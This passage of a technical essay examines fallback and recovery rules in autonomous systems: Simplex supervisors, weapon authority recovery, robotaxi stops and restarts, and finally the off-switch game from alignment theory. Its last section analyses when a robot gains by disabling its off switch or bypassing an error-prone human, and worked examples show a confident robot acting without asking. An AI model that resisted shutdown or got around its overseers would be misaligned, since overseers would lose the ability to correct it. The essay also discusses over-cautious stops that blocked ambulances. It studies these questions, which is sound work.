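Neural Simplex has two rules for returning control from the backup to the neural network. The first returns control only if a simulation of the network in control for a set number of steps shows that the supervisor would not have to intervene again. The second returns control once the machine is far enough from the boundary where the backup takes over. The simulated rover uses the second rule. At top speed, the backup takes over about 41 cm from an obstacle, but the network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 81 cm away. The extra 40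 cm is the distance the rover can travel in five control steps at top speed.

Phan and colleagues say that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the supervisor checks every command after the return and will take control back from a network that regained it too early. This is right if the supervisor's model and sensors are sound. The checks give no protection if the original problem was in a sensor that the supervisor also uses, as with the drone's satellite receiver.

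Neural Simplex also tries to remove the cause of a takeover by retraining the network on its mistakes. It does this while the backup is in charge and the network runs in shadow mode, proposing commands that are not carried out. The researchers tested this on a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The backup switches off the insulin pump. They started with a deliberately undertrained network, and the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

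*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, sets a stricter rule for returning control. Its supervisor checks the system at a fixed interval, Δ. It returns control to the mission controller only when the robot is in a smaller region inside the safe one, from which no command could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ. The mission controller then keeps control for at least one interval, which prevents control from switching straight back to the backup controller. The backup must also be able to bring the robot from any safe state into the smaller region in finite time, which rules out permanent lockout as long as the backup works as specified.

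The rule needs no knowledge of the mission controller because it assumes the worst about what that controller might do. Phan and colleagues object that this makes it more conservative than a rule that simulates the actual network. A long interval Δ keeps the backup in charge over more of the space around obstacles, while a short one makes frequent switching more likely.

In one test, a drone took 10 seconds on average to fly a short course with only its mission controller, which could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with only the backup and 14 seconds with switching in both directions, so switching back saved 10 of the 14 seconds that the backup alone added. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backup took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, and mission controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the supervisor had ordered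 the switch to the backup but the computer did not run it in time, so the crashes are evidence of a problem with the timing of the takeover, not with the rule for returning control.

A dwell time, the minimum period a backup controller must stay in charge after a takeover, can use up most of the benefit of switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) gave a delivery robot a learned controller and a slower backup. They required a dwell time because alternating too quickly between two controllers can make the system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. They set it to 12.45 seconds, the longest the backup needed to settle on the path from any state in its recoverable set, based on about 1.2 million simulations. At the backup's top speed, the robot covers about 6 m in that time.

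On a simulated 70 m track with sharp corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed as far as 1.375 m from its path, beyond the 1 m limit. With the supervisor, the robot stayed within 0.708 m of the path, but its average speed fell to 0.492 m/s. The backup alone averaged 0.490 m/s, so the supervised robot gained almost nothing from the faster controller. Jäger and colleagues attribute the lost speed to the long dwell time and a cautious estimate of the recoverable set. On a gentler track, where the supervisor seems not to have needed to intervene, the robot lost no speed.

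A fixed dwell time makes every recovery wait as long as the worst one. The researchers suggest an average dwell time as one alternative. It permits some quick returns if the average time between switches stays long enough, but it requires closer monitoring.

### Contract immediately, recover deliberately

Controllers in these experiments regain authority over steering, while Oktenli applies the same asymmetry to permission to use force. An article for the Modern War Institute describes a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target. Jamming and smoke degrade its sensors, and it correctly gives up permission to engage. Then its data link flickers back, or a target track becomes steady for a few seconds. If the software handles recovery as failure in reverse, it restores full permission at once.

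Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Before a weapon enters service, its designers should list the conditions that must hold for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking. If a mandatory condition fails, the weapon immediately loses authority to take the actions that depend on it. It regains that authority only after valid evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh approval, or some combination of these. Oktenli leaves the exact requirements to be set for each mission.

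Restored permission should also remain valid only while the evidence that justified it is unchanged. If the sensor image, the target track or the software version changes before the weapon acts, the permission lapses. Similarly, a camera image of an empty lawn might justify a descent by the drone over the town, but the permission should expire if a cyclist rides onto the lawn.

Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) computes a recovery score between 0 and 1 from five kinds of evidence: the trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the audit records, confirmation by operators, whether the anomaly has cleared, and how long the lockout has lasted. The score determines which of four re-entry phases the system may enter. Elapsed time should count only if a fault that was still present would probably have become apparent in that time.

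The reported results for CARA come from more than 27,000 simulated trials, and its documentation lists testing with real hardware as a remaining gap. CARA also lacks a proof that nothing can bypass the recovery check and a way to authenticate the hardware inputs. The lack of authentication is serious for a military system, because an enemy could use forged inputs to pass the recovery check.

*ARC-2*, the proposal for keeping AI systems in compliance with their authorizations, also restores authority in stages. A suspended system first runs in shadow mode, where a person must confirm every consequential output. It then works under full supervision for a set period and on a set list of tasks. Before it regains its authorization, auditors must analyze the root cause of the suspension and confirm the repair. The early stages help prove recovery because a system with no authority can't build a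 record of using it well.

Shihab and colleagues tested a similar asymmetric policy on 100 sequences of simulated signals. Their policy combines trust, stability and risk into a readiness score. It cuts authority at once if the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step, and raises it by one level after three consecutive readings that clear the next level by a margin. They compared it with a symmetric policy that also waits for three readings before cutting authority.

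When readiness fell abruptly, the asymmetric policy cut authority immediately, while the symmetric one took two steps longer. The asymmetric policy also began restoring authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 steps rather than 17.1. Both policies raise authority in the same way, so the asymmetric one probably started sooner because it had cut authority further and was climbing from a lower level. Stricter restoration settings lengthened the wait. Raising the margin from 0.03 to 0.07, for example, increased the delay from 9.2 steps to 12.6.

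The result reversed when the researchers spread the same decline over several steps. Over 5 steps, the asymmetric policy cut authority in only 4 of the 100 sequences, and over 10 or 20 steps it never did. Under this policy, agents kept more authority than their readiness justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the degraded phase, compared with about 10 under the symmetric policy. The asymmetric policy's cuts depended on how fast the score fell, regardless of how low it went. "Contract immediately" therefore protects against slow failures only if the supervisor also has a minimum acceptable score. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding one but have not tested it.

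### Jamming as a way to force a lockout

Slow recovery makes it easier for an enemy to disable a weapon by jamming it. With a dwell time of 60 seconds, a jammer that transmits for one second in every minute could keep the weapon locked out. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

Oktenli replies that full authority would only let a jammed weapon act on bad evidence. Fast recovery is also dangerous, because someone jamming the signal who can briefly clear it can choose when the weapon may fire. Oktenli would remove only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence, so a weapon might still engage some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

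This answer is convincing for a loitering munition near civilians, since the worst result of a lockout is usually a lost attack. It is much weaker for a system defending a ship or a base against incoming missiles, where a lockout may let the missiles through. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule, but does not specify one in the article.

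Some designers put the delay before the lockout. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes a trust system for the software tools that AI agents use to run communications networks. A tool is downgraded only if its trust score stays below a threshold throughout a waiting period. It must also pass through monitored and restricted states before its trust can be revoked, so one false reading cannot force a lockout. However, a compromised tool can keep its permissions for the whole waiting period, which is 24 hours in the paper's example. That may be tolerable for slow drift in a network tool, but the lockout has to be immediate when a drone is about to hit a building.

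### Leaving a minimal risk condition

A driverless car that has stopped in a minimal risk condition needs a rule for moving again. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares the existing requirements. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the condition only after self-checks, an on-board operator, a remote operator, or some combination of these have confirmed that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1:2024 requires human interaction every time. A car that resumed driving after self-checks alone could therefore comply with the EU rules but violate the ISO standard.

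In Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator checks the maneuvers the car proposes and accepts one of them. If the car cannot propose a suitable maneuver, German rules let the remote operator suggest another, while Swiss rules allow only a driver at the scene to move the car.

Beyond these conditions, Kröger and Brettin find the steps largely unspecified. The rules do not cover how to remove a car whose fault persists, or what to do with one that has lost only part of its equipment, such as a backup power supply. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons a car might stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and interference by passengers, and argue that the right way to resume depends on the reason.

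The EU condition can cause a harmful lockout. Suppose a sensor fails and the car stops in a highway lane. On a literal reading of the condition, the car must stay there until the fault is fixed, although creeping to the shoulder might be much safer. A better rule would separate permission to finish the trip from permission to make one short move to a safer place.

Moving is not always better, though. Kröger and Brettin point out that the connection to the remote operator may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged the pedestrian because it moved off again after the impact. The remote operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. Kröger and Brettin suggest that cars should perhaps not drive automatically in places where their fallback would leave the operator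 with that choice.

To explore what operators would face, the researchers drew decision trees for five of the causes in two sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. Many branches ended with a car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The trees show that the decisions are complicated, but they cannot show how often real operators would get them wrong.

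### What a lockout costs

A manual reset depends on a person who can be reached and can see the machine's condition. Kröger and Brettin note that a remote operator relies mainly on data from the stopped car, including data from the sensors that may have caused the stop. The same operator may be responsible for several vehicles and may have to make a difficult decision after hours with little to do.

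Waiting for such a person also delays recovery. A spacecraft between planets can usually wait, but the medicine on the drone may spoil, and a car in a traffic lane is dangerous for as long as it stays there.

False alarms make careful resets harder to sustain. Spending half an hour on each of the 10,098 alarms that the drone's detector raised in a million flights would take a technician about 5,000 hours, or 51 hours per real fault. A technician who pressed the reset button without looking would be right 99 times out of 100. Management would see faster deliveries, and the supervisor's latch would soon add only a short delay. A detector with fewer false alarms would therefore improve restoration as well as the decision to stop.

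Nuclear operators have faced a similar problem with safety injection, the emergency system that pumps cooling water into a reactor. An early NRC review noted that operators apparently had no specific criteria for telling a spurious injection from a necessary one, and had to rely on judgment and experience. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators mistakenly cut back the emergency water because a misleading level reading suggested that the reactor's cooling system had too much water, and part of the core melted.

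The review considered giving operators a diagnostic tool with definite criteria, and a specific procedure for recovering from an unneeded injection. The procedure would have to let the automatic system start again if conditions got worse. When the drone's technician resets the system, the mission controller should likewise regain its authority while the supervisor stays on, so that a wrong diagnosis leads to another stop instead of a crash.

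## When stopping endangers other people: driverless cars

Driverless cars in San Francisco have caused trouble both by stopping in traffic and by moving again too soon after a stop. Complaints about unnecessary stops came first and may have influenced what one company's cars did after a crash.

### Cones on the hood

In 2023, Google's sister company Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in the city. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of the problems such cars cause by stopping. In one report, the city's transport agency complained that the cars repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes, holding up buses, light rail and streetcars.

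That July, the protest group Safe Street Rebel showed that anyone could cause such a stop. Its members put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars, and each car stayed still until someone removed the cone. The group opposed an expansion of paid driverless service, which state regulators approved in August. The same month, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of the North Beach neighborhood and could not move out of the way.

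The protesters needed only a cone to exploit the cars' bias toward stopping, much as an enemy can exploit a weapon's by jamming its sensors. Programming the cars to ignore objects on the hood would have been dangerous, because the object may be a person. In the Cruise crash that October, remote staff watching the video first saw the pedestrian on the car's hood.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside crossed an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the path of the Cruise car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

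| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
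| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software abandon the maneuver |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the software either moved the car out of traffic or kept it in place, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case it wrongly registered a side impact and pulled the car over.

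Before the impact, the problem was too little containment, because the car intervened too late. It had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in the next lane, and its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her. Braking as soon as she entered its own lane would have avoided the collision. A stronger bias toward stopping would have helped at that point, but it would not have prevented the dragging by itself, because the car did stop.

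After the impact, the immediate error was choosing to pull over as the fallback, which was the most dangerous option available with a person under the car. A designer could reasonably have considered it cautious, because leaving the lane is usually safer than blocking it. The rule for moving again was also too lax. It didn't require the software to confirm that the road around and beneath the car was clear, so one wrong diagnosis was enough to set the car in motion.

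In November, Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the part that detects collisions. The company reported that a car with the update would have stayed where it was. The software kept both fallback states, but the update changed which one it would select after this kind of crash.

As a more general safeguard, Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. This would protect people even when the software misjudges the impact. The Cruise staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, so a short wait would probably have been enough.

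Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suppose its cars had a minor or major collision every 100,000 miles (a rate invented for illustration) and waited for one minute after each, blocking a lane. They would then block lanes for a total of 100 to 1,000 minutes for each dangerous case. On city streets, at most 17 hours of scattered one-minute delays seems acceptable to prevent a serious injury. On a freeway, where a stationary car is more dangerous, the answer would be less clear.

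Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged a design that let the car move so soon, but has no direct evidence of this. If so, pressure to fix one fault led to another. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes a later recall for the opposite problem, unexpected braking that could cause a driver close behind to hit the car.

Nobody learned how well the post-collision update worked in regular driverless service. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025). By then Cruise had gone out of business.

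### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped abruptly at dark traffic lights. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car asks remote staff to confirm its choice before it goes ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. The resulting delays added to the congestion.

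GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere. People had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a fire crew on its way to the burning substation lost several minutes freeing another car.

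Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked in smaller outages. Its main fix was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for emergency crews. On the day of the outage, it paused the service, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

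The remedy makes sense if the cars were usually right and requested confirmation they didn't need. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence of that, but Waymo did not publish how often staff overruled a car, which would be better evidence. Most of the checks were unnecessary if staff corrected one request in 1,000, but if they corrected one in 20, cars that asked less often would make many more mistakes.

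In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith sees a problem with the fallback as well. He wants a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions, and doubts that a car belongs at Level 4 if it waits for help in an active lane where a human driver would not stop. On this view, Waymo's cars should need to wait less often and should wait in better places.

Smith also points out that the cars would have received no help if the blackout had cut off the mobile network. Even with a working connection, a company that sorts and assigns requests poorly can add to the delays caused by its shortage of staff. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and staff who help each car separately may fail to free the one that is holding up the rest.

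### How a fleet can stall

Ordinary requests for help can stop a large part of a fleet. Suppose a company has 300 cars on the road during a blackout. Each moving car asks for help once every 20 minutes on average and stands still until it gets an answer. The staff answer 10 requests a minute.

At first, all 300 cars are moving and send 15 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 5 cars a minute. The growth then slows, because a stopped car sends no new requests. When B cars are waiting, the backlog grows each minute by

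(300 − B)/20 − 10 = 5 − B/20.

This reaches zero when B is 100, so the backlog levels off near 100 stopped cars. About 63 cars are waiting after 20 minutes and 95 after an hour. Once the backlog levels off, each car waits about ten minutes for an answer that may take a few seconds to give.

The table shows what happens if the company or the conditions change. The staff clear 10 requests a minute in every row.

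| Situation | Requests per minute at the start | Cars stopped once the queue settles | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one request per car every 2 hours | 2.5 | Hardly any | Very short |
| Blackout, one request every 20 minutes | 15 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| Same blackout, but traffic jams double the requests | 30 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Same blackout, with 600 cars | 30 | 400 | 40 minutes |
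| Same blackout, with requests cut to one every 40 minutes | 7.5 | Hardly any | Short |

In the original blackout, the staff can keep only 200 cars moving. A fleet of 100 cars would get through with hardly any delay, which is consistent with Waymo's experience that its checks worked in smaller outages. Each car on the road beyond the first 200 adds one stopped car. A company that expands its fleet without adding staff may therefore see no problem until the next large outage.

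The company can still choose where the surplus cars wait. If it parks 100 of them at the curb as soon as the power fails, about 200 remain in service, as before, but far fewer block the road. It should park slightly more than 100 because requests arrive irregularly and staff need some spare capacity. Waymo gained this advantage by having its cars pull over and park, but only after the backlog had formed.

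Testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem, because a blackout disrupts the whole fleet at once. If each of the 300 cars instead had an independent 1% chance of being stuck at a given moment, about three would be stuck on average, and 100 would almost never be stuck together. A blackout is a common-cause fault, like the jammer that disables all three of a drone's satellite receivers.

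The threshold for stopping should therefore depend on what the other cars are doing. Suppose a wrong move at an intersection causes 10,000 units of harm, and a confirmation check always prevents it. If a check causes 1 unit of harm in ordinary traffic, a car should request one whenever the chance of a wrong move exceeds 0.01%. If the same check causes 100 units of harm in a blackout, because it lasts longer and blocks more people, the threshold rises to 1%. A car with a 0.1% chance of error should request a check on an ordinary day but go ahead without one in the blackout.

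But a blackout can also make a mistake more likely, since human drivers may ignore the rule about taking turns. If the chance of error rises to 2%, the car should still ask. A company would need to estimate both changes before programming its cars to be more decisive.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The outage affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police.

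Passenger Lu Guanggu was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour a recorded message cited a network problem as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

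So this car could still drive. If it could leave the carriageway once someone responded to an emergency call, it had probably stayed there because it lacked permission or instructions to move, and a different fallback might have let it pull over at once. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also suspected that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central system, and said they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

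A stop in a lane is much more dangerous on a fast road. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 40 km/h, the driver needs about 27 m to stop behind a stationary car. At 80 km/h, the driver needs about 75 m, so a bend or a truck ahead can easily hide the stationary car until the driver is too close to stop. Videos from Wuhan showed some of the stopped cars after other vehicles had run into them, but police reported no injuries.

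Pulling over does not always clear the road, so a good fallback has to include a suitable place to stop. Tandon and colleagues note that during severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as designed but still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

The Chinese government responded by refusing to issue new driverless car licenses to any company and telling cities to review the cars' safety, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the decision. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets or enter new cities, and Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and that licensing resumed gradually. By late July, neither Baidu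 nor the government had published details of what caused the outage, so other companies could not check whether their own cars had the same weakness.

In August, China released its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and specifies when a car must begin a minimal risk maneuver and how the car must carry it out, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

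*China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft required a car to stop after a collision. If a person failed to take over when asked, the car had to be able to change lanes and stop where it would not obstruct traffic. The Cruise crash shows why the collision rule should take priority when the two conflict. Sidley also found that the draft relied on undefined words such as "reasonable" and covered Level 4 much more briefly than Level 3, although a Level 4 car may have nobody on board who can move it.

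### Blocked emergency crews

The people most affected by an unnecessary stop may be far from the car. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car froze across a street in Austin, and an ambulance heading to a mass shooting had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

At a hearing the next day about the San Francisco blackout, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, said police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. One of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo during the outage. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it did not want this to become routine.

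Remote assistance is supposed to make such rescues rare. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistance staff, split between the United States and the Philippines, who advise the cars but do not steer them. The company said it had increased its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis, but did not say by how much. Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and they refused to say. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate how large an outage a company's staff could handle.

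The person confirming a decision can also be wrong. US accident investigators reported one case in which a remote worker told a Waymo car to continue past a school bus whose warning lights were flashing. Sending every doubtful case to a person therefore adds delay without guaranteeing the right answer.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless-car developers about a pattern of cars interfering with emergency crews. It had documented cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, driving into emergency scenes, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergencies were rare "edge cases", called for immediate work on the problem and planned to meet the developers by the end of the month.

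Making the cars quicker to stop would keep some from driving past flares into emergency scenes, but it would also lead more of them to block ambulances. Tandon and colleagues argue that cars need to recognize police officers and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. Such a car could stop or get out of the way as an officer directed, but it would also need a way to reject instructions from people pretending to have authority.

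### What the new American rules require

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

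In the queue example, an ambulance crew that joined the end of the line would wait ten minutes. A company can meet the 30-second limit only if emergency calls go to the front or to separate staff. A quick answer is still of little use if the person who answers has no authority to move the car. An order to leave a zone is also of little use if the car is waiting for confirmation or is surrounded by other stopped cars.

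California also requires companies to report system failures and immobilized vehicles. These reports could provide some of the missing evidence on false stops if regulators knew how long each stop lasted, where it happened and whether continuing would have been safe.

In Texas, a company needs state authorization to run driverless cars commercially. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists the requirements, which include the ability to reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. If Texas interprets that term as SAE International does, a car could meet this requirement by stopping in its lane, even in front of an ambulance. Companies must also give the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. In June, Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement and a process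 for public complaints. Complaints can reveal stops that leave no crash report, but they will overrepresent busy places, where more people see the stops.

### Floods, fireworks and a railroad crossing

Waymo's cars continued to make errors during 2026, both by driving into hazards and by stopping where they blocked traffic. In May, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It updated the software, but another car later drove into floodwater in Atlanta. When heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic, and the company paused its service there.

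After the blackout, Waymo added information about power cuts, but this could not help with a flood. Each new kind of disruption can confuse many cars at once, so a company needs a fallback that works even when it has not foreseen the cause. A fallback also depends on resources that holiday crowds can use up, such as the battery charge a car needs to pull over. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July.

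The day before the November flooding, news broke that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents that included cars entering construction zones. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. At the end of that week, it issued a recall over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic, according to AutoSpies' *Google Recalls Robotaxis Because They Can't Deal With Road Closures*.

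Later in November, a Waymo car stopped on railroad tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through a barrier, breaking it and the car's rear window, but nobody was hurt, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*.

Like the Cruise car, this one moved soon after stopping, but here moving was clearly better than waiting. A rule that always required human confirmation could have left the car in front of a train. The rule for moving again should depend on the danger that remains. After a possible collision with a person, the car should stay still until someone has checked. On railroad tracks, it should leave by the safest route while checking that nobody is in the way. The hardest case would be a collision on the tracks, because both dangers are present and there may be no time to ask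 anyone.

### Crash rates and the case for caution

Waymo has good evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The company's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Both figures come from Waymo, and the second is based on a small number of crashes, but the differences are too large to dismiss easily.

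These results predate the largest disruptions. By 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities and provided about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo. The crash rate may have changed as the cars entered new cities and drove in worse weather. One company's results also cannot show that driverless cars in general are safe, since Cruise and Baidu used different software and fallbacks.

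Crash rates also leave out much of the harm from stopping. A crash can count against a robotaxi if a driver hits it while it is stationary, but it may not appear in the company's figures if the driver swerves around the robotaxi and hits someone else. The figures will almost certainly leave out the harm to a patient who gets worse because a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance.

Even so, the known harms from these stops are smaller than the benefit that Waymo's crash results suggest. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and the clearest documented harms from the San Francisco blackout were delays. Banning the cars to prevent such delays could increase the number of serious injuries if people went back to driving themselves.

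The companies also have a reasonable case for caution. When a car is unsure whether an intersection is clear, waiting a few seconds usually does little harm, while a wrong guess can kill someone. When a service is new, engineers have few miles of driving from which to estimate the chance of error, and the fleet is too small to block much of a city. Waymo's confirmation checks were a sensible choice under those conditions. Some of its low crash rate may come from its cars' readiness to stop, although the published results are not enough to separate that effect from better driving.

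The comparison with human drivers' crash records is a strong reason to keep driverless cars in service, but it does little to justify leaving them stopped in the middle of the road. It also cannot settle how often the cars should stop. To decide that, a company would have to compare its current stopping rule with an alternative on the same cars. If Waymo can let its cars wait at the curb, or answer more requests during an outage, it can keep most of the safety benefit and block fewer ambulances.

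## What alignment theory says about deferring and doing nothing

Waymo's cars ask remote staff for confirmation because engineers programmed them to. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, study whether an agent's own goals could give it a reason to ask and to accept the answer. This matters if a mission controller becomes capable enough to get around its supervisor, because the bias toward stopping would then have to come from how the controller itself makes decisions.

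### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for one person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that is worth U to the person, and it has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
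- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then allows the action, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A rational person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so the expected value of deferring is E[max(U, 0)]. The expected value of acting is E[U], and that of switching off is 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than either, and it is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains by getting information before it commits, as with option value.

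*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a version of the game in which the value of the action is drawn at random before the robot moves. Suppose that value is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring keeps the whole benefit of the good case and avoids the loss in the bad one. Its advantage over the next best option is 6 units, but this shrinks as the robot becomes more certain and reaches zero when the robot is completely certain. If the good case had a probability of 0.99, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, an advantage of 0.2.

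The robot also has to treat the person's choice as evidence about U. If the person pressed the switch at random, deferring would give a mix of the results of acting and switching off. If the person decided by coin flip, deferring would be worth −1 in the example, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

In the basic game, asking carries no penalty. If waiting lowered the payoff by 1 unit, the unsure robot would still do better to ask, but the confident one would act at once. Waymo made a similar trade-off when it decided that its cars should cross dark intersections more decisively.

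### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε. In the good case, the robot now gets its 10 units only with probability 1 − ε. In the bad case, it loses 20 units with probability ε. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 20 × ε = 6 − 14ε.

This falls below 0, the value of switching off, when ε exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The unsure robot should therefore defer even to a rather unreliable person, but switch off if ε is above this threshold.

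The confident robot, however, bypasses the person even when the rate of human error is small. With a 0.99 probability of the good case, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, which falls below the 9.7 for acting once ε exceeds about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

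People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so a fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which the person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, the person wrongly blocks the +10 action about 27% of the time and wrongly allows the −20 action about 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4.

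In the model of *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), allowing for human error also gives a robot a reason to seek confirmation. Suppose each answer is wrong 20% of the time, so that deferring is worth 3.2. If the robot follows the majority of three independent answers, the error rate falls to 10.4% and the value of deferring rises to about 4.5. Asking the same tired operator three times would help much less, because the errors would have a common cause.

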